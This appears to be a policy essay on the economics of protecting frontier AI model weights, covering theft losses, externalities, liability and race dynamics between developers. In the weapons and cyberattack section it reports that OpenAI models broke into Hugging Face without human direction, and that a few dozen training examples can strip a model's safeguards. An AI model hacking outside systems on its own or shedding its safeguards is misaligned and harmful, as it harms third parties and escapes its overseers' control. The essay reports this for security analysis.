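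The missing measures were far more ordinary than eight layers of security or an isolated network. The Board didn't work out what they would have cost, but competitors already had similar controls, which suggests they were affordable. Even states that can use exotic methods don't need them when an old key still works, so the case is good evidence against the idea that a company might as well spend nothing on keeping states out.

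The case is weaker evidence that Microsoft could have kept this attacker out altogether. The Board showed that better controls could have blocked or exposed one route, but the group might have found another. It had been active for more than twenty years and had been linked to attacks on Google in 2009 and the security company RSA in 2011. When the Board reported, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key. In January 2024, the company also disclosed that another state's hackers had got into its corporate email.

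The Board judged Microsoft's decisions partly by how much its products matter to more than a billion customers. That tests whether Microsoft spent enough from society's point of view. It doesn't show that the company spent too little from its owners' point of view, since much of the harm fell on the governments whose email the group read. Joyce (2024), a member of the Board, writes in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that Microsoft has since made a significant effort to improve its basic security. Microsoft may have realised that it had been wrong about the risk, like the ransomware victims who broadened their defences after an attack. But the official report also gave the company a new private reason to spend more, because it publicly blamed the company.

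### How AI changes the price of defence and attack

AI may make some of the most expensive defences much cheaper. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a certain property whatever input it receives. RAND's design for level 5 data centres relies on formal methods for its most critical parts. If AI can write the proofs cheaply, such data centres should become cheaper.

AI tools that find software flaws can help both developers, who can repair the flaws, and attackers, who can exploit them. If AI cut the cost of finding a serious flaw from $2 million to $200,000, a criminal syndicate could afford the search with the $1 million that RAND assumes it can spend on one operation. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects AI to make attackers with modest resources increasingly powerful. Criminals might then pose a threat to developers that only states once posed.

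In Ebel and Mitra's model, AI's effect on security spending depends on whether the attacker or the defender gains more from it. If AI halves the cost of each attempt in the example above, the cost of deterrence rises from $6.9 million to $14.4 million. That is more than the company has to lose, so its best budget falls to zero. If AI also doubles the protection that each dollar buys, the cost of deterrence falls to $7.2 million, and deterrence is worth paying for again.

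Proofs about software don't stop an employee from taking a bribe, and they wouldn't have made Microsoft retire its old key. Suppose that AI closes the software route for free in the example with four routes. Closing the other three then costs $4.5 million, so full protection is a better bargain than before. But a company that buys nothing else still has an 88 per cent chance of a breach.

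## What a stolen model costs its owner

A thief who copies model weights leaves the original behind, so the developer can keep selling the same service, and its customers may never hear of the theft. The size of the developer's loss is therefore much less obvious than the size of the thief's gain. This weakens one argument for leaving security to AI developers, which is that they would be foolish not to guard the few files and methods that hold so much of their value.

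### Concentrated value

A carmaker whose designs are stolen still has factories and dealers that the thief lacks. An AI developer would keep fewer advantages after a theft, because it rents much of its computing power and its staff can leave. Its main advantage over rivals is its models and its methods for making them. A rival with the weights could offer the same service without paying for the research or training.

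Anthropic has published unusually detailed accounts because it sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives that expense for the first half of the year. The figure covers the whole company rather than one model, but it far exceeds the training costs of under $200 million that RAND cited in 2024 for two leading models.

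Investors value the company at far more than it spends. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a closing price of $97 a share. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports a valuation of more than $2 trillion at that morning's opening price of $111.50. The two valuations must be based on different share counts, because the price fell by only 13 per cent during the day. The calculations below use the lower valuation, $1.3 trillion.

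Anthropic can also afford good security. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its funds at $131 billion before the share sale. The sale raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but this doesn't mean the company is short of money. Mowshowitz explains that its rising share value forced it to revalue notes it had issued.

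Anthropic's managers may also have less reason than most to neglect the long term. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October and amended on 2 November, a special share gives the founders 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote. Founders who expect to stay in charge have less to gain from a cut in security spending that improves results for two years but then leads to a theft. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of other people it affects and a stated public purpose. That allows them to spend more on security than profit alone would justify, but it doesn't require a particular amount.

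Anthropic's registration statement also warns investors about theft. According to the summary in *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), the company describes model weights as high-value targets for state espionage. It says that third parties have tried to copy its models, and that copying could make its products less distinctive and help competitors launch cheaper ones. It adds that it could face regulatory action, a damaged reputation and lost business if it failed, or seemed to have failed, to keep foreign states away from its technology. Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the list shows which losses Anthropic considers possible but not how large it expects them to be.

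### Why the owner may lose little

The owner of a stolen model loses only the future profit that the thief's copy takes away. Training cost is a poor measure of this loss. If a model cost $1 billion to train, the thief may save up to $1 billion, but the owner spent that money before the theft and still has the model.

The current weights also account for little of the company's $1.3 trillion value, which equals about 19 years of sales at the third-quarter rate. If a better model replaces the current ones after six months, they will bring in about $34 billion before then, or 2.6 per cent of the company's value. Investors are therefore paying mostly for growth and for models that don't exist yet and so can't be stolen.

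Stolen methods can hurt the owner for longer than stolen weights, but this difference may be shrinking. In Mowshowitz's reading of the registration statement, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to develop better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. A thief could then use a stolen model that is good at AI research to help build the next one, and the owner would keep losing sales after its old model had become obsolete.

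For now, a developer can fall behind its rivals within months. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 per cent in the third quarter, but Mowshowitz thinks this was disappointing by the company's standards, partly because its models had fallen behind in practical use.

A state may also want a model for purposes that cost the developer no sales, such as finding flaws in other countries' software. If the state passes the model to its own companies, and they sell it only in a market the developer doesn't serve, the developer loses nothing directly. Large American and European customers would probably avoid a service they knew ran on stolen weights, since they would risk lawsuits to save some money.

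The developer may never discover the theft. It would still lose any sales that the thief took, but its managers would blame ordinary competition and have no reason to regret their security budget. Fines and reputational damage follow only if the theft becomes known. A developer therefore has less reason to look for thefts than to prevent them, because discovering a successful theft may lead to losses it would otherwise have avoided.

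### Learning from a model's answers

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, the rival sends the model many questions, records the answers and any reasoning that comes with them, and trains its own model to respond the same way. The rival needs computing power and a model to train, but it doesn't need to break into anything, because the developer sells the answers. The resulting model may imitate the original well on some tasks and badly on others.

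In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI warned that AI companies based in China were extracting capabilities from American frontier models (Townsend, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven kinds of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including illicit distillation. Only one of the cases it describes involved the company's most capable classes of model, Fable and Mythos, and that was a case of distillation. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common distillation is.

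Distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of another, weakens the owner's own incentive to guard the weights. If rivals can already get much of what they want this way, theft of the weights adds less to the owner's loss. Keeping the weights on an isolated network also doesn't stop a paying customer from recording answers, so the developer has to spend separately on detecting suspicious accounts.

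But the agencies' warning also weakens one objection to the concentrated-value argument. The companies distilling American models build AI products and evidently think those models are worth copying. If a state stole weights, such companies would be willing to take them, and some might compete with the developer abroad. State theft is therefore more likely to harm the developer commercially than if only an intelligence service had a use for the model.

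### A rough estimate

A simple formula for the developer's expected loss from one theft is:

profit lost to the thief per month × months until a better model replaces the stolen one × probability that the thief undercuts the developer

Anthropic's revenue averaged $5.65 billion a month in the third quarter, according to its accounts. The other inputs to this estimate are assumptions, chosen to show how the result changes. If a thief who undercuts the developer takes 10 per cent of its sales, and half of the lost revenue would have been profit, the developer loses $283 million in profit a month.

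The figure of one half is a guess at how much the developer would save by serving fewer customers. Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million in the quarter doesn't help with this estimate, because the company would still have been worse off with fewer sales. Rijo reports that Anthropic rented $5.0 billion of computing power at short notice, at well above its usual prices, so losing some customers would have let it cut this spending. But it had also signed commitments worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and would have to honour them even if its customers left.

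Suppose the stolen model's advantage halves every six months and the thief needs three months to start selling. The total loss then equals about six months of losses at the full rate. If the advantage halves every twelve months instead, the total equals about fifteen months.

If there is a 10 per cent chance that the thief undercuts the developer, the expected loss is $170 million per theft. The table changes one assumption at a time and then all three together.

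| Assumption | Basic value | Expected loss with a low value | Expected loss with a high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sales lost | 10% | $34 million (2%) | $509 million (30%) |
| Months at the full rate | 6 | $85 million (3) | $424 million (15) |
| Chance that the thief undercuts the developer | 10% | $17 million (1%) | $848 million (50%) |
| All three together | | $1.7 million | $6.4 billion |

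The highest figure is 3,750 times the lowest, although none of the assumptions is absurd. A developer's security chief and its finance director could both use this formula honestly and get very different figures.

To set a security budget, the developer needs to know the chance of a theft as well as the loss from one. If the chance is 20 per cent a year, the basic estimate gives an expected loss of $34 million a year. Where the 37 per cent rule holds, the developer should add at most $12.5 million to its security budget, enough for about thirty engineers at $400,000 each. The highest estimate in the table raises that limit to about $470 million. The rule can fail against states, but even then, a company that counts only its own losses would not spend more than the expected loss it could prevent.

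The formula can also overstate the loss. If distillation would have cost the developer 6 per cent of its sales anyway, the theft adds only 4 percentage points, and the basic estimate falls to $68 million.

Other omissions make the estimate too low. The developer might keep its customers by cutting prices. A 10 per cent price cut would cost it twice as much as losing 10 per cent of its sales, because it would still pay to serve every customer. The government might also intervene. Zhou reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, and that the company suspended all customers' access to them until the restrictions ended. If a theft led to an order that stopped all of Anthropic's sales for two weeks, the company would lose about $2.6 billion in revenue and, by the same assumption as before, $1.3 billion in profit. Even a 10 per cent chance of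 such an order would add about $130 million to the expected loss.

The estimated loss is much larger when based on share prices. If Anthropic's shares fell by the 6.32 per cent that the Council of Economic Advisers found after thefts of intellectual property, its owners would lose $82 billion, nearly 500 times the basic estimate. That figure is an average of only five thefts, and it probably shouldn't be applied to a company whose products become obsolete so quickly. Even a fall of 0.1 per cent, though, would cost Anthropic's shareholders $1.3 billion. If investors took a theft as a sign that the company couldn't protect its future models either, the fall in share value could easily exceed the profit lost on sales.

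The concentrated-value argument is therefore stronger when a theft becomes public. A state that wants to keep using the stolen model, and to steal the next one, has good reason to keep the theft secret.

### What developers do

Developers take espionage seriously. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, describes a Financial Times investigation published on 24 November. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and a former director of the National Security Agency sits on its board. Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence agencies for jobs that involve monitoring its staff, and a former deputy director of the CIA sits on its national security advisory council. Meta's laboratory for the most advanced AI has a building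 that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit.

These measures target spies and disloyal employees. Anthropic says in its registration statement that people have applied for jobs under false identities and that it expects more to do so. It also warns that states or competitors could pressure employees after they join.

Companies that expected to lose nothing from espionage probably wouldn't do all this. But hiring a few well-known former officials is cheap for a company with $131 billion, and it also reassures customers and investors who can't inspect the defences. How difficult the weights are to steal is a better test of how much a company expects to lose.

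On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers (summarised in Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3 on RAND's security scale, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said the companies were "not even fully" at that level.

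Anthropic disputed how the newspaper described the assessments and said that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. That is a fair reason to doubt the rating's precision. The rating could be too low if RAND missed some safeguards, or too high if it missed weaknesses such as forgotten passwords or unwatched servers.

Anthropic's own account is close to the reviewers'. According to Faisal, the company conceded in its August 2026 risk report that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It said its current safeguards were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that combine several software flaws nobody else has discovered. It also said that no frontier developer could stop such attackers, but that it was investing heavily in becoming able to. A company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness, so this admission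 is better evidence than an outside rating. It doesn't show how well Anthropic would resist a state that used simpler methods, like the old signing key used to get into Microsoft's email service in 2023.

So Anthropic and its critics disagree about whether it has quite reached level 3, but neither side suggests that it has reached level 4.

### Incentives, cost or time

A developer that stops near level 3 is doing roughly what we would expect of a firm that considers only its own losses. Criminals who stole weights would probably try to sell them or demand a ransom, and the developer would soon feel the effects. A state might use stolen weights quietly for years. If a developer protected itself only against thefts that would clearly hurt its business, its security would be good against criminals but poor against states.

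The same pattern would appear if the developer cared a great deal about state attackers but found the remaining measures too burdensome. The burden is more operational than financial. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports Rosen's view that stronger security would require developers to cut systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information. These changes could slow the development of new models.

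Anthropic's accounts give an idea of how much delays from tighter security could cost. Its revenue grew by about 14 per cent a month between the second and third quarters. If tighter security delayed new models by one month, and sales then ran a month behind where they would have been, monthly revenue at the third-quarter level would be about $680 million lower and monthly profit about $340 million lower. That lost profit is ten times the yearly expected loss from theft in the basic estimate, and the shortfall would recur every month while the growth lasted. Within four months, it would exceed even the highest estimate of the expected loss from theft, about $1.3 billion a year. Real measures might delay research by days instead of a month. Society also wouldn't lose all of the profit, because much of it would go to rivals, but the developer's managers would still count all of it as a loss.

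A developer weighs the burden of a security measure against its own incentive to adopt it, so when it rejects a measure, it is hard to tell whether the burden was too high or the incentive too weak. Turnstiles and background checks are easily worthwhile because they barely slow research. Isolating the network slows research more, so it may not be worthwhile to the developer, however rich the company is.

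Lack of time explains some of the gap. A security programme designed for a company with quarterly revenue of $1.4 billion had to protect one with quarterly revenue of $17.0 billion a year later. Some of the strongest protections also depend on buildings and chips that don't exist yet, so nobody can fairly call a developer negligent for missing level 5 of RAND's security scale in 2026. Developers have less excuse for missing level 3, because RAND published the scale in 2024 and level 3 measures such as storing the weights centrally don't need new chips. Rosen told the Financial Times that she and others had been warning about weak security for years.

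Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks AI developers' spending on security doesn't match what they say about the dangers of AI. She thinks they could do much more and should be required to. If she is right that affordable measures remain, lack of time is a poor excuse for not having started on them. But neither she nor the reviewers have published a list of those measures with prices, and the developers haven't published their security budgets. Without this information, nobody can show that OpenAI or Anthropic spends less than its own interest requires. At the low end of the estimates above, even a theft that was certain to happen would cost the owner less than $2 million. A developer that counted only this loss would be right to leave its weights vulnerable to theft by a state.

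## What a stolen model costs everyone else

A developer that expects to lose only a few million dollars from a theft has little financial reason to keep a state out. Other people could lose far more, but almost none of that harm would appear in the developer's accounts. The thief might use the model for cyberattacks or weapons work, give its own country's military and spies an advantage, or speed up its AI research.

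### Cyberattacks and weapons

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and monitor customers for such requests. A thief can undo that training and run the stolen copy unmonitored. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that thieves wouldn't face the legal and commercial pressures that encourage developers to release models safely.

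The best evidence of danger comes from hacking. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without a human directing the attack. OpenAI expects such attacks to become more common as models with these skills spread (Rowe, 2026, *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company*). The attack should not have been a surprise, since expert assessments and test results already suggested that frontier models could do this (Barry, 2026, *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*). In August, more than 100 signatories of an open letter warned that hospitals and companies could soon be at risk from AI-enabled attacks (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*).

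A frontier model can do serious damage, but it is much less clear how much damage a theft would add. A state that can steal the weights already employs skilled hackers, and criminals can already use weaker models. The stolen model would probably help the state most by letting it attack many more targets at once.

There is less evidence on weapons. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, compares frontier AI with nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens, and argues that the worst cases in each could kill at least thousands of people within months. To indicate the scale for pathogens, Ortega cites the more than 7 million deaths from COVID-19. But the case for AI rests on expert warnings and a trend in developers' own risk ratings, and Ortega wrote that the systems available in March 2025 didn't appear to pose much danger.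 Models have improved a great deal since then. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay written after Anthropic's Mythos Preview model showed a jump in hacking ability, forecasts that a similar jump in biology is plausible within six to twelve months.

The harm from a stolen model also depends on who steals it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most small groups lack the computing power and technical skill to run and modify models of this size. To use a model stolen by a state, a terrorist group would need that state's help or a second leak. The state has good reasons to withhold help and prevent leaks, since the model's spread could arm its enemies and reveal the theft.

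### Gains for a rival state

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the strongest claims about military gains. His *Situational Awareness* (2024) argues that a lead of even a few months in superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could give a country a decisive military advantage, and that China could wipe out an American lead by copying one file. He compares this to the Nazis getting a duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos.

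He did not think this applied to the models of the time. He wrote that stealing GPT-4 without the methods behind it wouldn't help China much. He also predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within one or two years. That period has passed, and we can't tell from the public record whether he was right.

The evidence for intelligence gains is more concrete. On 2 December 2026, US security agencies said that several AI companies had told them of discoveries that weaken some encryption now in use. *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Organisations can switch to newer encryption, but that protects only what they send afterwards. The National Security Agency says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate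 encryption upgrade after private warnings*). A state that stole these discoveries, or a model that could repeat them, might be able to read messages it had stored for years. The governments and banks that sent those messages would bear the loss, which outsiders can't estimate because they don't know what the messages say.

The size of the external loss also depends on whose losses we count. A military advantage for China is a loss for the United States, but it is a net loss for the world only if it makes war, coercion or accidents more likely.

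### Faster research by a less careful developer

A stolen model could also help the thief build better ones. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists this among the dangers of weight theft, alongside large-scale misuse. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) argues that if China stole a model that could automate AI research, its energy supply and willingness to build on a large scale could shift the balance of technological power in its favour.

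Aschenbrenner is more worried about safety. He argues that a rival who stole such a model would probably skip precautions to get ahead, and that American developers would then feel they had to hurry too. He thinks a lead of one or two years leaves reasonable time to make very capable AI safe but one or two months leaves none, so on this view the theft endangers everyone, including the country that committed it.

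The argument holds only if the stolen model is good at research, the thief has enough computing power to use it, and the thief is less careful than the victim. The first condition is becoming easier to believe, since Anthropic plans to use AI to develop better AI. A large state could plausibly have the computing power, though American export controls on chips are meant to make it harder to get. Aschenbrenner offers little evidence that the thief would be less careful, beyond a general expectation that China may be less cautious.

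*AI Security Priorities* says theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". That estimate seems too high for released models, because developers can fall behind their rivals within months. It could be right for a model that speeds up research so much that a few months' lead keeps growing.

### What a large ratio does to the budget

If these losses are as large as some of these writers fear, the externality ratio γ for a stolen model is far above the 4 that NotPetya produced. The same formula as before, applied to the firm with $400,000 of potential private loss, gives these results:

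| γ | Society's best budget | What the firm spends | Cost to society of the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $431,000 | $60,000 (14%) | $859,000 |
| 100 | $1.51 million | $60,000 (4%) | $13.1 million |

The security budget that is best for society grows much more slowly than γ, because each further dollar removes less risk. When γ rises tenfold, the budget rises only 3.5 times. With the model's second breach function, the budget less than doubles, from about $567,000 to $1.06 million. People who disagree widely about γ may therefore disagree much less about what a developer should spend.

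Owners have more reason to protect models that are worth more to them. In the next table, the external loss stays at $40 million while the private loss rises.

| Private loss | γ | Firm's best budget | Society's best budget | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | 100 | $60,000 | $1.51 million | 96% |
| $4 million | 10 | $406,000 | $1.58 million | 74% |
| $40 million | 1 | $1.5 million | $2.16 million | 31% |
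| $400 million | 0.1 | $4.96 million | $5.21 million | 5% |

The shortfall never quite disappears, but in the last row it costs society only about $12,000 in total. People who trust developers to guard such valuable assets are therefore right that the assets' value reduces the shortfall, and they would be right about how much if the external loss stayed fixed.

The external loss probably won't stay fixed. A model that is better at finding software flaws earns its owner more and is also more dangerous if stolen. If the private loss rises tenfold to $4 million and the external loss rises tenfold to $400 million, the ratio between them, γ, is still 100 and the shortfall is still 92 per cent. As long as the two losses rise in proportion, the firm never spends more than about a tenth of what is best for society.

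### Limited liability

A law that made developers pay for all the harm caused by a stolen model would turn external loss into private loss, but not completely. A developer's shareholders have limited liability, so like the owners of the $50 million firm in the earlier example, they can't lose more than the company is worth. If the company can't pay for all the harm, victims can't claim the rest from the shareholders' own savings.

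Suppose that a theft has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, and that the courts would award damages for all of it. The expected harm is $1 billion. But a company can lose no more than it is worth, so one worth $1.3 trillion, like Anthropic on its first day of trading, faces an expected loss of at most $130 million. A developer worth $10 billion faces at most $1 million. Neither has a financial reason to care whether the disaster causes $10 trillion or $20 trillion of harm.

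For the biggest developers, the limit on liability is very high. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a March 2026 funding round that valued OpenAI at $852 billion, more than a hundred times what NotPetya cost its victims' customers. A company worth that much could pay for the damage from nearly any cyberattack on record, so limited liability gives it little reason to ignore ordinary disasters. But much of its value depends on expected growth, and would fall as soon as investors blamed the company for a catastrophe. By the time a court ruled, the company might have far less money to pay damages.

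Many victims would never get to court, because they would have to show that the attacker used the stolen model and that the attack would have failed without it. It is hard to see who could sue over a lost military lead. *The Open-Weight Paradox* also points out that liability influences businesses but does little about non-commercial misuse, so it would not deter a spy agency that runs the model itself.

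### Reasons to expect a lower ratio

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case of model weight theft as of December 2025. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes two lesser breaches and doesn't mention stolen weights in either. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages, and in April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview.

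If there have been no thefts, that is a reason to think theft is unlikely. A lower probability of theft reduces the expected losses of the developer and of everyone else in the same proportion, so it lowers the right budget but leaves γ unchanged. γ would fall only if thieves had taken weights and done little harm with them, which may have happened in secret. But a harmless theft of a 2023 model would be weak evidence about the harm from stealing a model that can break into other companies by itself, and even weaker evidence about more capable unreleased models.

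The argument from open-weight models is better. Their developers publish the weights for anyone to download, so if an open-weight model soon matches the stolen one, the theft gives the thief only a head start. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) cites research that put the lag behind closed models at six months or more, and says the gap was closing. Researchers quoted in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) say China's open-weight models are narrowing its gap with the United States. Distillation may shorten the lag further. The US agencies' September warning covered six Chinese firms, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

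A short lag limits the owner's loss as well as the external loss. Suppose that a theft costs outsiders $300 million a month and the developer $30 million a month until an open-weight model catches up. If that takes six months, outsiders lose $1.8 billion and the developer loses $180 million. If it takes three months, both losses halve, and γ is still 10. Open models lower γ only if they reduce the public's loss by a larger proportion than the owner's.

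The argument that open models will soon catch up anyway is weaker for unreleased models, which may stay inside the company for months. If open models trail released ones by six months and the developer waits four months to release, a thief who takes the model at the start of that wait is ten months ahead of open models. The months before release may also be the most dangerous. AI Frontiers suggests using them as an "adaptation buffer", in which defenders use the new model to repair flaws before attackers get anything similar. A theft takes that advantage away. If the harm a stolen model can do halves every three months as defenders catch up, a thief with a six-month lead can do 75 per cent as much harm as one with a permanent lead, and a thief with a ten-month lead can do 90 per cent as much. Some internal versions are also more dangerous than anything on sale, because developers remove the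 safeguards for testing or train the model to be as dangerous as possible to see what it could do.

Wider access can also do good. If a thief sells the model cheaply and the developer has to cut its prices, customers gain what the developer loses. When this accounts for the developer's whole loss, the customers' gain cancels an equal amount of external loss, and γ falls by 1. It falls further if lower prices bring in people who couldn't afford the service before. These reductions matter a lot if γ was 1.5 but hardly at all if it was 100. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting access to models may even undermine the safety it is supposed to protect, but that argument is about weights anyone can download and study. A state that keeps an unreleased model for its spies gives the public no access, so the argument gives very little reason to lower γ in that case.

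### A judgement, not a measurement

Estimates of γ vary widely with the assumptions. In the insurance-market scenario, an attack on the US power grid costs at least $243 billion. If stealing a model adds 1 percentage point to the chance of such an attack, the expected external loss is $2.43 billion. Dividing this by the previous section's basic estimate of the owner's loss, $170 million, gives a γ of about 14. If the theft adds 0.1 points, γ is 1.4, and if it adds 10 points, γ is 143. If the theft adds 1 point but the owner's loss ranges from its highest to its lowest estimate, γ ranges from 0.4 to about 1,400.

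We can't determine from data which of these is right, because γ for a stolen AI model depends on events that haven't happened. Any figure for it is a judgement about how likely those events are. AI Frontiers has also promoted a proposal to estimate the cost of severe AI disasters the way US insurers already have to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. It would be useful to make people write down their assumptions, but the resulting estimates would still be judgements.

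A rough estimate of γ is sometimes enough to choose the right defences. In the earlier example, a state can reach an asset by four routes, each of which costs $1.5 million to close. Suppose the developer stands to lose $2 million and counts only its own losses. It expects to lose about $1.9 million with every route open, so it won't pay $6 million to close them all, and closing only some would also cost more than it saved. Society does better with all four closed once γ exceeds 2.2, so someone who estimates γ at 10 and someone who estimates it at 100 would both want all four closed.

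## Security in a race between developers

A frontier AI developer can afford guards, encryption and security engineers, so the main drawback of strong security may be delay. Researchers can lose months waiting for permission to run experiments, and a rival that doesn't wait may release a better model first. How much the delay hurts the developer therefore depends on what other developers do.

### How strong security slows research

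AI researchers run long series of experiments on a model, using the results of each to choose the next. The draft level 5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues would move this work to a network with no outside connection. Within that network, systems that handle the weights would sit in a smaller enclosure that runs only code tested and signed in advance. These rules would cover studies of how a model works inside as well as training, so they would slow safety research too. Data from outside could enter only after software and then a person had checked it for hidden attacks. Only the most heavily vetted of five tiers of staff could enter the secure areas unescorted, and even they would have to work in pairs.

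Suppose each experiment takes one day and depends on the result of the previous one. A researcher can run 20 in a month of 20 working days. If each experiment must first wait half a day for a reviewer, the researcher can run only 13. The developer could shorten the wait by hiring more reviewers, but each of them is another person a foreign intelligence service could recruit.

Spending on security can also delay a developer. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024), a former member of Anthropic's security team, guessed that level 5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, but said this was not a well-calibrated estimate. A company that moved a third of its budget from computing power to security would run fewer experiments, which would slow its progress.

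### A game with two developers

Two developers, A and B, each expect a yearly profit of $10 billion. Each can either stay fast or lock down, which means adopting security that stops state attackers.

- Locking down costs $1 billion in money.
- If only one developer locks down, its models fall behind and $3 billion of its profit goes to the other.
- A state steals the model of any developer that stays fast and gives it to a company that undercuts both. Each theft costs each developer $2 billion.

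The table gives A's profit and then B's, in billions of dollars.

| | B locks down | B stays fast |
|---|---|---|
| A locks down | 9, 9 | 4, 11 |
| A stays fast | 11, 4 | 6, 6 |

Whatever B does, A earns $2 billion more by staying fast, and the same is true of B. Both therefore stay fast and earn $6 billion each, although each would earn $9 billion if both locked down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises because locking down causes delay. If locking down cost only money, each developer would pay $1 billion to save $2 billion, whatever the other did.

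Now suppose that customers reward security. If only one developer locks down, $3 billion of profit moves to it, which cancels its loss from delay.

| | B locks down | B stays fast |
|---|---|---|
| A locks down | 9, 9 | 7, 8 |
| A stays fast | 8, 7 | 6, 6 |

Each developer now does better by locking down, whatever the other does. Any reward from customers above $2 billion would have this effect. Without any reward, a developer would still lock down on its own if each theft cost it more than $4 billion.

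### How a race differs from an ordinary externality

With an ordinary externality, a developer doesn't want to pay for strong security because most of the benefit goes to outsiders. In a race, it wants the security but can't risk being the only one with it. One way to tell the two situations apart is to ask whether the developers would vote for a rule that bound them both. In the first game they would, because each would earn $9 billion instead of $6 billion.

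Developers would vote against a rule requiring them all to lock down if each theft cost them only $170 million, the basic estimate of the owner's loss in an earlier section. Locking down would then cost each developer $1 billion and save it $340 million, however much outsiders stood to lose. Under these assumptions, the race stops developers from locking down only when a theft costs each of them between $500 million and $4 billion. Below that range, only the losses of outsiders could justify locking down, and above it no rule is needed. Since estimates of the owner's loss run from under $2 million to $6.4 billion, we can't assume that developers are in a prisoner's dilemma just because they compete.

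### Testimony and measurement

Most of the evidence that racing weakens security is testimony. Mitch and colleagues cite former employees of frontier developers who said the companies were lax about safety and security because they did not want to slow progress. Brundage, who worked at OpenAI until 2024, argues in *Why Security Comes First* (2025) that a company could slow its research and products and help its competitors if it pushed very hard on security and others did not. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduces a 2026 statement on the pace of AI development, which describes "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down alone. Brundage and Ladish know the companies from inside, but both also want governments to act on security, and neither estimates how much speed a developer would lose.

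Brundage gives more direct evidence of the effects of competition in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Outside testers typically had days or weeks with a new model in 2025, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held a model back for many months. Brundage accepts that better procedures explain some of the change, but blames competition for the rest because companies kept releasing models with flaws they could easily have found. This evidence concerns safety testing, however, and a company could rush its tests while still guarding its weights well. On security, Brundage points out that developers expect extremely capable systems within months or years, while RAND thinks developers are years from being able to stop sophisticated state attackers. That gap could exist without a race, because secure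 buildings and chips take a long time to make.

Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, part of a scenario called AI 2027, predicted that until 2026 leading American developers would gain more from giving many employees access to the weights than from restricting it. Dean assumed that about 1,000 people at such a company used the weights in their daily research. He expected developers to reach level 3 in 2026, once their models became valuable for AI research. Security reviewers gave OpenAI and Anthropic ratings close to that late in the year, though this doesn't prove that Dean's reasoning was right. Security professionals polled at Dean's workshops broadly agreed that developers would need government help to reach level 5, and tended to think it would take more than six months. They were estimating the time needed to build the defences, which could be long even if the finished system slowed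 research very little.

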